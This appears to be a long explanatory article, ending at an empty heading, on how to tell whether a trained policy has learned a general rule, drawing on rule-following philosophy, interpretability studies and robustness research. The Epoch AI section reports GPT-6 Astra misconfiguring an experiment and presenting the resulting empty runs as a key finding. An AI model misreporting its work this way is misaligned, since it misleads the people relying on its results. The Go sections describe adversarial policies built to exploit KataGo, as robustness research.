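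On Kripke's own solution, we can properly say that someone means addition if her answers agree with ours in enough cases and her mistakes aren't often bizarre. Barman and colleagues point out that a speaker belongs to a continuing practice in which others correct her, whereas a model is tested against a benchmark, which is an unchanging record of judgments about fixed cases. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further, concluding that a machine can match the results of addition without following the rule at all, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate and correct what one does.

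That may be right about the word "follow", but it doesn't help predict a policy's answers. Two identical copies of a network would give the same outputs even if users corrected only one of them, assuming the corrections did not change its weights. As Barman and colleagues say of Kripke's solution, the practice determines which answers are correct without showing what ability produces them.

### Slips, limits and partial rules

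Linguists distinguish a speaker's competence, which is what she knows of a language, from her performance, which is what she actually says, sometimes while tired or distracted. The same distinction applies to arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who occasionally forgets to carry a digit may still mean addition by "plus".

Here is how four ways of adding would do on numbers with random digits:

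| Way of adding | Two-digit numbers right | Twenty-digit numbers right |
|---|---|---|
| Carries correctly, with a slip in 1% of columns | 98% | 82% |
| Never carries | 30% | Almost none |
| A calculator limited to eight digits | 100% | None |
| A stored answer for every pair of two-digit numbers | 100% | None |

Only the top row involves slips. Someone who never carries makes a systematic error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case, in which a woman always gets the carrying wrong and answers 28 to 19 + 19, to object to the view that a person's rule is whatever she tends to answer. On that view, 28 would be correct by her rule and she could never make a mistake. To call an answer a slip, we need a reason besides the answer to think that the person has the rule.

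Without that requirement, a developer could excuse any failure as a lapse in performance. A tester can check for a lapse by giving the same problem again. A slip will usually disappear, while someone who never carries will answer 28 every time. Many networks always give the same output for the same input, so the tester would instead have to change something irrelevant, such as the order of the two numbers. The tester can also look at where the errors fall. Slips should occur in all kinds of columns, but someone who never carries will err only on sums that need a carry.

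The calculator and the stored table have identical scores in both columns, yet we would say that only the calculator adds. Its circuit would work on longer numbers if someone built it with more digits, while the table would need new answers. Philosophers have argued over a similar point about people, who can't add numbers too long to read in a lifetime. Simon Blackburn compared a person's ability to the fragility of a glass, which would break if struck near Alpha Centauri even though nobody can take it there. Boghossian replied that the glass could break there without changing its nature, but that a person would need an impossibly large brain to add such numbers. DT-Net is more like the glass, because researchers can give it a larger maze and more repetitions without changing its weights, whereas a network with a fixed limit on its input is more like the person.

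Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned a rule to get worse gradually outside its training range, as memory or numerical precision becomes a problem. In their addition experiments, models were nearly always right on numbers no longer than those in training, but accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Many of the six remedies they examined from earlier research let models handle longer numbers, but none removed the collapse. They conclude that the models had learned regularities tied to the training distribution.

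The collapse is good evidence that the model hasn't learned the principle in the output sense, at least for all whole numbers. It is weaker evidence that the model hasn't learned it in the method sense, because the eight-digit calculator also fails suddenly. Long numbers may put digits in positions that a network has never had to handle, and Barman and colleagues cite research showing that success on longer sums depends heavily on how a model represents position. A model might then have a usable procedure but be unable to apply it to those digits. Similarly, some of the models Lazić and colleagues trained could carry out deductions but could not tell unfamiliar names apart.

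A policy may also have learned only part of a rule, or an approximation of one. Quus matches addition when both numbers are below 57. DT-Net learned an approximation of dead-end filling, a method that is itself correct only for some kinds of maze. In such cases, saying where the policy is right, and how often, is more useful than deciding whether it "really" has the rule.

### Understanding as a matter of degree

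Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives a philosophical account of understanding as a matter of degree. On this account, a system understands some property of its subject if it has an internal model that tracks real patterns, has a stable connection to the subject, and supports reliable predictions. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Freeborn counts a pattern as real if a description of it is shorter than a full list of the data and predicts the data much better than chance. Understanding in this sense ranges from none, in a system that has only memorised its training data, to a great deal, in a system with a compact model that works under a wide range of conditions.

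Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often do understand, but in a "fractured" way. Their competence tends to consist of many fragments, each reliable in some area, instead of a few principles that cover everything. This would explain why the same system can solve a difficult problem and fail an easy one. It also suggests caution about perfect scores, since a test may cover only areas where the fragments work.

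But a shortcut can meet Freeborn's conditions for a real pattern. "Always move right" is much shorter than a list of routes through the 39 training corridors, and it predicts the correct route in all of them, so it captures a real regularity in those corridors. We still have to say which corridors we mean by "corridors in general" before we can judge whether a policy that has learned this rule understands them.

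Barman and colleagues propose testing two abilities that they consider necessary for forming general rules. Abstraction means replacing particular values with variables, and recursion means applying a procedure repeatedly to cases of any size. To test abstraction, they paired each of 214 school word problems from GSM8K with a variant that had the same structure but a different story and numbers. The model had to write down the general function and then apply it to the new numbers. Separating these steps can show whether a wrong answer comes from failing to find the rule or failing to apply it. But the test is finite, so by their own argument it can't prove that the model has the rule.

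### What a claim should state

The statement "DT-Net learned to solve mazes" is too vague to test. Anyone who claims that a policy has learned a principle should first state the domain, including the properties all its problems share. For DT-Net, the domain could be mazes without loops, from 9 by 9 to 99 by 99, that start at a dead end. To make a claim about mazes of every size, they would also have to state how much memory and how many repetitions the network may use.

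The claim should also include the tolerated error rate and the set of problems it is averaged over. For DT-Net on that domain, the 0.30% upper limit on the failure rate applies to the average over the ten sizes, not to each size. A policy can have a low average error rate and still fail on every problem of a rare kind. For example, if one sum in a thousand includes a number above the threshold of a quus-like rule, the rule is 99.9% accurate overall but wrong on every one of those sums. If such failures matter, the claim needs a separate error limit for each kind of problem.

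Finally, anyone who claims that a policy has learned a general principle should state whether the method matters. If the policy will only ever meet problems from a domain that its developers have tested thoroughly, correct answers may be enough, and looking up stored answers would work as well as calculating them. The method matters if people expect the policy to work on kinds of problems that the test did not cover. Anyone making a claim about the method should name the procedure and give evidence beyond the score, such as the pattern of the policy's mistakes or the computation inside the network.

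## Evidence from inside the network

A score measures only a policy's answers. Anyone who can inspect the inside of the network can also study how it computes them, which may show whether the policy has learned a general principle when no practical number of further tests could.

In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) calculated how many tests are needed to identify a rule from answers alone. Suppose a circuit, built from gates that each output 0 or 1, reads $n$ binary digits and always answers correctly. Adding one gate that recognises a single input can make the circuit wrong on that input and no other. There are $2^n$ such faulty circuits, one for each input, and each test can rule out only one. A tester who allows for one extra gate therefore has to try every input, which means about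 4.3 billion tests for a circuit that reads two 16-bit numbers. A similar result holds for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Adding the fault to a transformer requires one extra attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the input, and six extra numbers at each position.

The theorem doesn't show that training would ever produce such a circuit. In the same study, though, some transformers made no errors in extensive checks on binary addition but then made mistakes on a larger test set. If the circuit were small enough to understand, an inspector who could see its gates might find the extra one without running any tests.

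### Patching activations

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside trained networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say interpretability becomes necessary when someone has to know how a network produces a behaviour, for example to show that it lacks some ability or to give a guarantee that holds beyond the tested distribution.

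Researchers work mainly with activations, the numbers a network computes between input and answer. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations, such as the position of an exit. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. In the network that Du and colleagues trained on some wrong sums, the correct digit was often still readable in a middle layer when the final answer was wrong.

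Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Suppose a network controls the figure in the corridor, and a tester wants to know which part of it carries the exit's position to the choice of move:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect. Here the "clean" input has the exit on the right, and the "corrupted" one has it on the left.
2. Run the network on the clean input and save its activations.
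3. Run it on the corrupted input, but at one place overwrite the activations with the saved ones and let the rest of the computation continue.
4. Measure how far the output moves back towards the clean one, then repeat for other places.

If $m$ is the network's score for moving right minus its score for moving left, the share recovered is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

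Suppose $m$ is 4 on the clean input, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching. Patching then recovers 6 of the 8 points of difference, a share of 0.75, so the patched location carries most of the information that matters. A policy that always moves right has the same $m$ on both inputs, so patching has no difference to recover. The tester can see this from the outputs alone.

Before calling a component the mechanism behind a behaviour, researchers check whether it is necessary and sufficient. It is necessary if the behaviour disappears when they ablate the component (replace its activations with neutral values), and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both results with those for random components of the same size. They add that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to achieve because many behaviours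 depend on redundant pathways.

### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the whole algorithm that a one-layer transformer had learned for addition modulo 113. They trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right, but its test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

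The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds by rotating. It represents $a$ by the sine and cosine of the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. If $\theta$ is the angle for $a$ and $\varphi$ the angle for $b$, the network then finds the cosine of their sum using the identity

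$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

and the matching one for the sine. Finally it gives each candidate answer $c$ a score,

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of frequency $k$, and chooses the highest. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct sum. Elsewhere the terms tend to cancel. On a five-hour clock with two equally weighted frequencies, 2 + 4 works out like this:

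| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If the network used only frequency 1 with 113 numbers, the correct answer would score 1 and the answers on either side of it would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

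The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network's loss, a measure of its error, much higher. Removing everything else from the scores cut the loss by 70%. That is good evidence that the finished network no longer relied on stored answers, since removing answers it still needed would have raised the loss.

Nanda and colleagues also applied these ablations to earlier stages of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training data. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation algorithm developed, but the test loss barely changed. Test performance improved sharply only afterwards, as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised solution. At pass 9,000, the test score therefore barely reflected an algorithm that was already largely in place.

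*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler network that adds on a 23-hour clock. In the memorising phase, a network that had memorised 3 + 5 also got 5 + 3 right, but it failed on pairs it hadn't seen in either order. It would therefore have had a perfect score on a test set made up only of swapped training pairs.

The same study explains how the individual neurons, each unreliable alone, produce the right answer together. For an idealised network with evenly spread neurons, the score of candidate $c$ for the sum $x + y$ modulo $p$ is proportional to

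$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}\,[c = x+y] + \frac{p}{4}\,\big([c = 2x] + [c = 2y]\big),$$

where each square bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo $p$ and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the correct answer 8 scores 10.5, while 6 and 10 score 4.75 and everything else scores −1. The correct sum wins for every pair. The formula also identifies the likeliest mistakes if something disturbs the network, which a perfect score could not do.

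The analysis supplied evidence about the network's method. It was not needed to show that the answers were right, because the domain is small enough for a tester to try all 12,769 sums.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that solve this task equally well may not use the same method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One was standard, and the other always gave equal attention to both numbers. They concluded that the standard network used the rotation method, which they named the "clock". The other used a "pizza" method, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and works out which slice it falls in. For a single frequency, the scores are

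$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both midpoints fall on the centre, so one circle gives the same result for a sum of 8 as for a sum of 10. A network can make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left the second network only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the standard network.

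In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there were ever two algorithms. They downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and analysed whole groups of neurons together. In both networks, the groups formed the flat disc expected of the pizza method. Both networks also responded more strongly when the two numbers were close on the circle, which was supposed to happen only with the pizza method. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same results. The researchers conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

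An earlier paper by much the same group had already proposed a single description for all these networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares them to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder is a partial clue to the number, and each frequency in a network supplies an approximate clue of the same kind. On this view, clocks and pizzas would be two ways of implementing one algorithm, just as programmers can write breadth-first search with different data structures.

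Researchers therefore still disagree about whether networks learn one algorithm or two, even on a tiny task where they can inspect every weight. They disagree partly about how much detail counts as "the algorithm". The dispute barely weakens the conclusion that these networks learned to add, because each proposed method gives the right sum for every pair if it uses enough circles. It matters more for predicting errors, because the pizza method is weakest on numbers at opposite sides of a circle.

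Researchers can also miss an algorithm because they represent the data poorly. An earlier study of multiplication modulo a prime found that networks seemed to use every frequency, with no simple pattern. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026), this was due to the order in which the researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat. Multiplying two numbers means adding their positions in this list, counting from 0, so 4 × 3 is $2^2 \times 2^3 = 2^5$, which is 2. Listing the numbers in this order reveals that the network uses a clock-type method. The failure of Knutson and colleagues to find a clear algorithm in most of their maze networks is therefore only weak evidence that those networks had none.

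### Patching as a pass-or-fail test

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried to turn patching into a test that could be reported beside an accuracy score. The task was to translate requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each database has a schema, which lists its tables and columns. For example, the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" refers to the column `website` in the table `backup`, so the correct query is `SELECT website FROM backup`. Since the requests use synonyms, the intended method is to look up the real names in the schema.

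The experiment used two copies of a language model with 33 million weights, previously trained only on short stories. The schema accompanied every training example for one copy and none for the other. The table gives both copies' results on unseen questions.

| Schema in training | Schema in test | Whole query correct | Table and column names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
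| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The copy trained without schemas could not look anything up, yet it got 93.5% of the names right. It had presumably learned which names tend to go with which words, and the same pairings recurred in the test.

For the patching test, Habibi and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema. They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct word to an alternative, as the difference between the two words' output scores. A pair passed if it met three rules:

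- **Sensitivity:** changing the word in the schema changes the preference by at least 0.4.
- **Localisation:** patching the clean activation at that word's position, in a single layer, recovers at least 90% of the change.
- **Reuse:** the layer that most often gives such a recovery across all the pairs also gives one here.

Suppose the preference is 2.0 with the clean schema and 0.5 with the altered one. The change of 1.5 meets the first rule. If patching one layer raises the preference to 1.9, that recovers 93% of the change, which meets the second rule. The third rule depends on whether patching the most common layer also works for this pair.

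The copy trained with schemas passed on 76 pairs, and the copy trained without them on 59. There were 20 pairs for each kind of change:

| Change to the word | Passes, trained with schema | Passes, trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym, both words used as column names | 11 | 5 |
| Synonym, neither used as a column name | 16 | 9 |
| Unrelated word, both used as column names | 15 | 14 |
| Unrelated word, neither used as a column name | 19 | 17 |
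| Unrelated word, only one used as a column name | 15 | 14 |

The synonyms account for 13 of the 17 extra passes. With unrelated words, the rules hardly distinguished the two copies.

The copy that had learned with schemas passed the test for schema lookup on 76% of pairs, and the copy that had learned without them passed on 59%. A pass on any one pair was therefore only 1.3 times as likely from the first copy, which makes this a poor test of any single model. Without the second copy for comparison, nobody could say whether 76% was good.

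This is probably because a network can satisfy both rules without looking names up. The first rule tests only whether a word in the prompt affects the output. The second is easy to satisfy in the early layers because the two prompts differ in a single word, so overwriting that word's activation there nearly restores the clean prompt, whatever the network does afterwards. The first three layers accounted for 89% of the schema-trained copy's passes.

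Habibi and colleagues argue that their rules separate the copies better than accuracy does, because the copies differ by 17 percentage points on the rules and about 5 on names. But the copies also differed by 22 points in the share of whole queries they got right, so an ordinary score had already separated them more widely than the rules did. An even simpler test would be to keep the request and rename the column in the schema, because a model that looks names up would use the new name.

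The thresholds of 0.4 and 90% were also chosen by hand. The schema-trained copy stayed 10 to 20 points ahead with other values, so the ranking is fairly secure, but the pass rates can't be interpreted without the thresholds. Habibi and colleagues say that setting the thresholds properly will require networks whose mechanism is already known. They also warn that patching can put a network into states it would not normally reach, where an output may recover for the wrong reason.

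### Proofs about a whole network

A mathematical proof could remove the need for such thresholds. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of a network's mechanism to prove how accurate it is across all possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This task has about 16.8 million possible inputs.

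These networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Attention rises by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in a number's size. A network puts roughly half its attention on the 50 when given 50, 49, 49 and 49, and almost all of it when given 50, 40, 40 and 40.

Running a network on every input also proves its accuracy, but it takes a lot of computation. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues showed that a network of this design must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, so it is enough to check the simpler ones.

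| Proof | Operations, roughly | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler inputs | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first. Its guarantee needs no sampling and covers inputs that nobody has tried. But proving that a policy makes no mistakes requires covering every input, and this proof leaves out nearly 5% of them.

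The guarantees weaken because no explanation captures a network exactly. Each part the explanation leaves out adds a small error, and a proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst way. In the real network the errors mostly don't, but Gross and colleagues could not show why without the full calculation. They expect the problem to grow in networks with more layers.

According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), such proofs have been limited to picking the largest number, modular addition and related operations, and people have had to write them by hand. Other researchers prove something narrower. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that find a part of a vision network and prove that it agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. That shows the explanation is faithful in the region, but not that the network's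 answers are right. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a mechanism found on one input persists for all inputs close to it. Its method has scaled to four layers on an artificial task, and its case study of removing unneeded parts used a network with 1,218 weights, compared with about 780,000 in DT-Net, which is itself small.

For larger networks, the evidence still comes from patching and ablation on chosen inputs, so, like a test score, it may not apply to other inputs. A mechanism that explains a network's behaviour on loop-free mazes might not be the one it uses when there are loops. Barez and colleagues note that published findings often rely on selected examples or narrow distributions, and that most methods for tracing a computation in a language model explain only one token at a time, but a long answer may depend on thousands of tokens.

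## What robustness requires beyond a harder test set

A policy is robust to a specified set of changes, and greater difficulty is only one possible change. A maze solver may handle larger mazes but fail when the mazes contain loops, the images are blurred, or an opponent chooses the mazes.

### Average and worst-case robustness

Write $\Delta$ for the set of changes and $s(\pi,\delta)$ for the share of problems that a policy $\pi$ solves under change $\delta$. Its average and worst-case robustness are

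$$R_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{\delta \in \Delta} q(\delta)\,s(\pi,\delta), \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_{\delta \in \Delta} s(\pi,\delta),$$

where $q(\delta)$ is how often each change occurs. If a policy solves everything under nine equally common changes and nothing under a tenth, its average is 90% and its worst case is zero. The average depends on the frequencies, which a tester often has to guess. The worst case depends only on which changes are in the set. For the policy that always moves right, it is 100% if the set contains only longer corridors, and zero once the set includes corridors with the exit on the left.

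The difference matters most when someone wants the policy to fail. Suppose one problem in 10,000 causes a failure. An ordinary user has a 1% chance of meeting such a problem in 100 uses and a 63% chance in 10,000 uses, but an opponent who has found one can present it every time. A randomly drawn test set measures average performance, usually under a single change.

### Principle without robustness, and the reverse

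A policy that gives the right answer throughout a domain is robust to every change within that domain. But a policy can have learned the principle without being robust if a change goes outside the domain, or if "learned the principle" refers to the policy's method. Some of the models that Lazić and colleagues trained had a usable method of deduction but failed when the problems contained unfamiliar names. Similarly, a self-driving car may have learned the correct rule for giving way and still fail to give way when glare hides the other car.

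A policy can also be robust for reasons that have little to do with the principle. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) trained networks to drive a simulated racing car. Networks that had learned to drive slowly usually completed new tracks where faster networks had crashed. Sharp turns are easier at low speed, so the slower networks didn't need a better understanding of racing.

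### From one shifted test to another

If success under one shift predicted success under others, a single shifted test might be enough. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They trained seven language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on at most 128 examples from one dataset, then tested them on seven other datasets. The table shows percentage accuracy after training on 128 examples from SNLI, averaged over three runs, where guessing would score 50%.

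| Model | SNLI (in-distribution) | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 13B | 80.4 | 61.4 | 54.7 | 54.8 |
| OLMo2 7B | 90.6 | 70.7 | 56.9 | 64.6 |
| OPT 2.7B | 94.2 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 50.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 94.3 | 78.2 | 68.8 | 49.5 |
| OPT 13B | 95.3 | 82.0 | 70.2 | 48.6 |
| OPT 30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 69.6 |

The MNLI column fits an older finding that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy often rise together, but the PAWS column doesn't. OPT 30B had the best MNLI score and was no better than guessing on PAWS, while OLMo2 32B was the best on PAWS but well behind on SciTail.

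Two shifted scores can rise together simply because both follow the in-distribution score. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured each model repeatedly during training and predicted its score on each shifted test from its in-distribution score. They then correlated the prediction errors, or residuals:

$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}), \qquad e^d_t = s^d_t - f^d(s^{\text{in}}_t).$$

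Here $s^{\text{in}}_t$ is the in-distribution score at checkpoint $t$, $s^d_t$ is the score on shifted test $d$, and $f^d$ is the fitted prediction. Suppose the predictions for two shifted tests at one checkpoint are 70% and 60%, and the model scores 74% and 57%. The residuals are +4 and −3 percentage points. If the two residuals usually have opposite signs across checkpoints, their correlation is negative.

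The same two tests could correlate positively in one model and negatively in another, and the correlations were no stronger in larger models.

If several policies all score 100% on the original test, that score can't predict which of them will do better on other tests. In this experiment, doing better on one shifted test than the original score predicted was not a reliable sign of doing so on another.

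The experiment covers one task and models of up to 32 billion weights, and the researchers could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets before. Some scores stayed close to chance throughout, so their changes are mostly noise and a weak correlation is to be expected. The results show that one shifted test can't replace the others, but not that shifted tests are generally unrelated.

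Experiments on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, also give evidence against relying on in-distribution accuracy. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments by Clymer and colleagues across several distribution shifts. Neither in-distribution accuracy nor adding a few training examples from the target distribution predicted how well a reward model would work on that distribution.

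### Benchmark leaders at a research group

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output by the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best two models averaged 65%.

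In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and reports that none met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure from the first round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In general, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that involved judgement.

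This is limited evidence about robustness. The leading models did not have perfect benchmark scores. Unlike ordinary benchmark questions, the tasks also required models to gather context, use tools and exercise judgement, and an average score can't show which of these requirements caused the trouble. The first round's results also exclude a basic chart-making task, which Epoch had removed because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

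### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for KataGo's worst case by training a second program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but had no access to the network's weights.

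The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented this mistake and trained a new adversary. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to defend and the adversary captured.

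This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against the protected program when the program played without search. KataGo normally searches ahead before each move, and each position it examines counts as a visit. With 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the protected program still lost 95.7% of its games. The original version lost 72% of its games even with ten million visits.

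The adversary won every one of more than 1,000 games against a Go program about as good as a top-100 European player. It still loses to amateurs, so it had not learned to play Go well.

KataGo beats the strongest Go players, but it lost to an opponent that ordinary amateurs can defeat. Tests against stronger conventional players would not have exposed this weakness, because such players have no reason to steer the game into the odd positions that reveal it.

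### Attempts to defend KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, which was to start a small share of its practice games from positions that contain the cyclic attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

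| Defence | New attack | Visits by defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
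| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and the rules then forbid it to recapture. The other attacks are variations on the ring. People can defend against them as easily as against the original, but the defense that the trained programs had learned did not transfer.

After nine rounds, the defences did let the program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, and the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits. Defending against a known attack also took much less compute than finding a new one. Yet a developer who tested the program only against known attacks would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

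Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should be an easy case for robustness. The players' legal moves are limited, the programs are far better than people, and amateurs can learn to stop the attack. Yet none of the defences the team tried withstood newly trained adversaries. The team suggests training on a much larger variety of attacks, or using a defence that keeps learning while opponents look for weaknesses. The reported win rates apply to programs from 2022 to 2024 and may not hold for later versions.

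The same cycle occurs outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Retraining cut one attack's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker found a different weak point. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, argues that such defences work against particular attacks but usually offer little resistance to others.

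### Reading too much into a failure

It is also a mistake to conclude from failure on a harder test that a policy has not learned the principle, or that a whole class of policies cannot learn it. In several studies, programmatic policies, which are short programs in a restricted language, did better than neural policies on new or larger problems. The usual explanation was that programs generalise better than networks. Rajabpour and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons and found that training details explained much of the difference.

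In the car-racing comparison, the reward at each moment was

$$\beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|,$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ is the distance from the centre line. With $\beta = 1$, the networks completed the first training track in 54 seconds on average, faster than the program's 61, but crashed on both new tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues halved $\beta$, which made speed less valuable. Average lap time rose to 77 seconds. Of the 13 networks that learned to complete the training track, 76% also completed one new track and 69% the other. On a second training track only four networks out of 15 learned to finish a lap, but all four then completed both of its test tracks.

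The original crashes showed that those networks were not robust to the new tracks, but not that neural networks could not learn to drive on those tracks or that the crashed networks had failed to learn how to steer.

The second comparison changed what the policy could observe. The policy had to escape from a maze, and it was trained on small grids and tested on a 100 by 100 grid. The scores are average rewards, with a maximum of 1.

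| Policy | Small mazes | 100 by 100 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Program that senses nearby cells | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Network that sees the whole grid | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Network with a memory that senses nearby cells | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Simpler network that senses nearby cells and receives its own last action | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A policy that senses only nearby cells receives much the same inputs in a large maze as in a small one. Changing the observations therefore removed most of the shift, so the network did not have to learn to cope with it. That may be what a developer wants, but it makes the perfect score on large mazes weaker evidence of a general principle. Rajabpour and colleagues note that such a policy can succeed by following the right-hand wall. In sparse mazes they designed so that this strategy isn't enough, a network with memory scored only 0.09, even at the 20 by 20 size used in training.

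On the sparse mazes, a system that uses a language model to write programs found breadth-first search and solved both sizes. But the comparison was uneven because breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump between distant cells, and the researchers ran the system only once.

Changing the details doesn't always help. In a third task, a car had to leave a parking space. Six of 15 networks solved all 100 test starts when the gaps were as wide as those in training, but none did when the gaps were narrower, and the networks' average success rate fell from 86% to 18%. Two of 30 programmatic policies solved every start in both settings, though the programs' average on the narrower gaps was slightly lower than the networks', at 16%. Which type generalises better therefore depends on whether one counts perfect policies or compares average success.

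### Building a test that separates the rules

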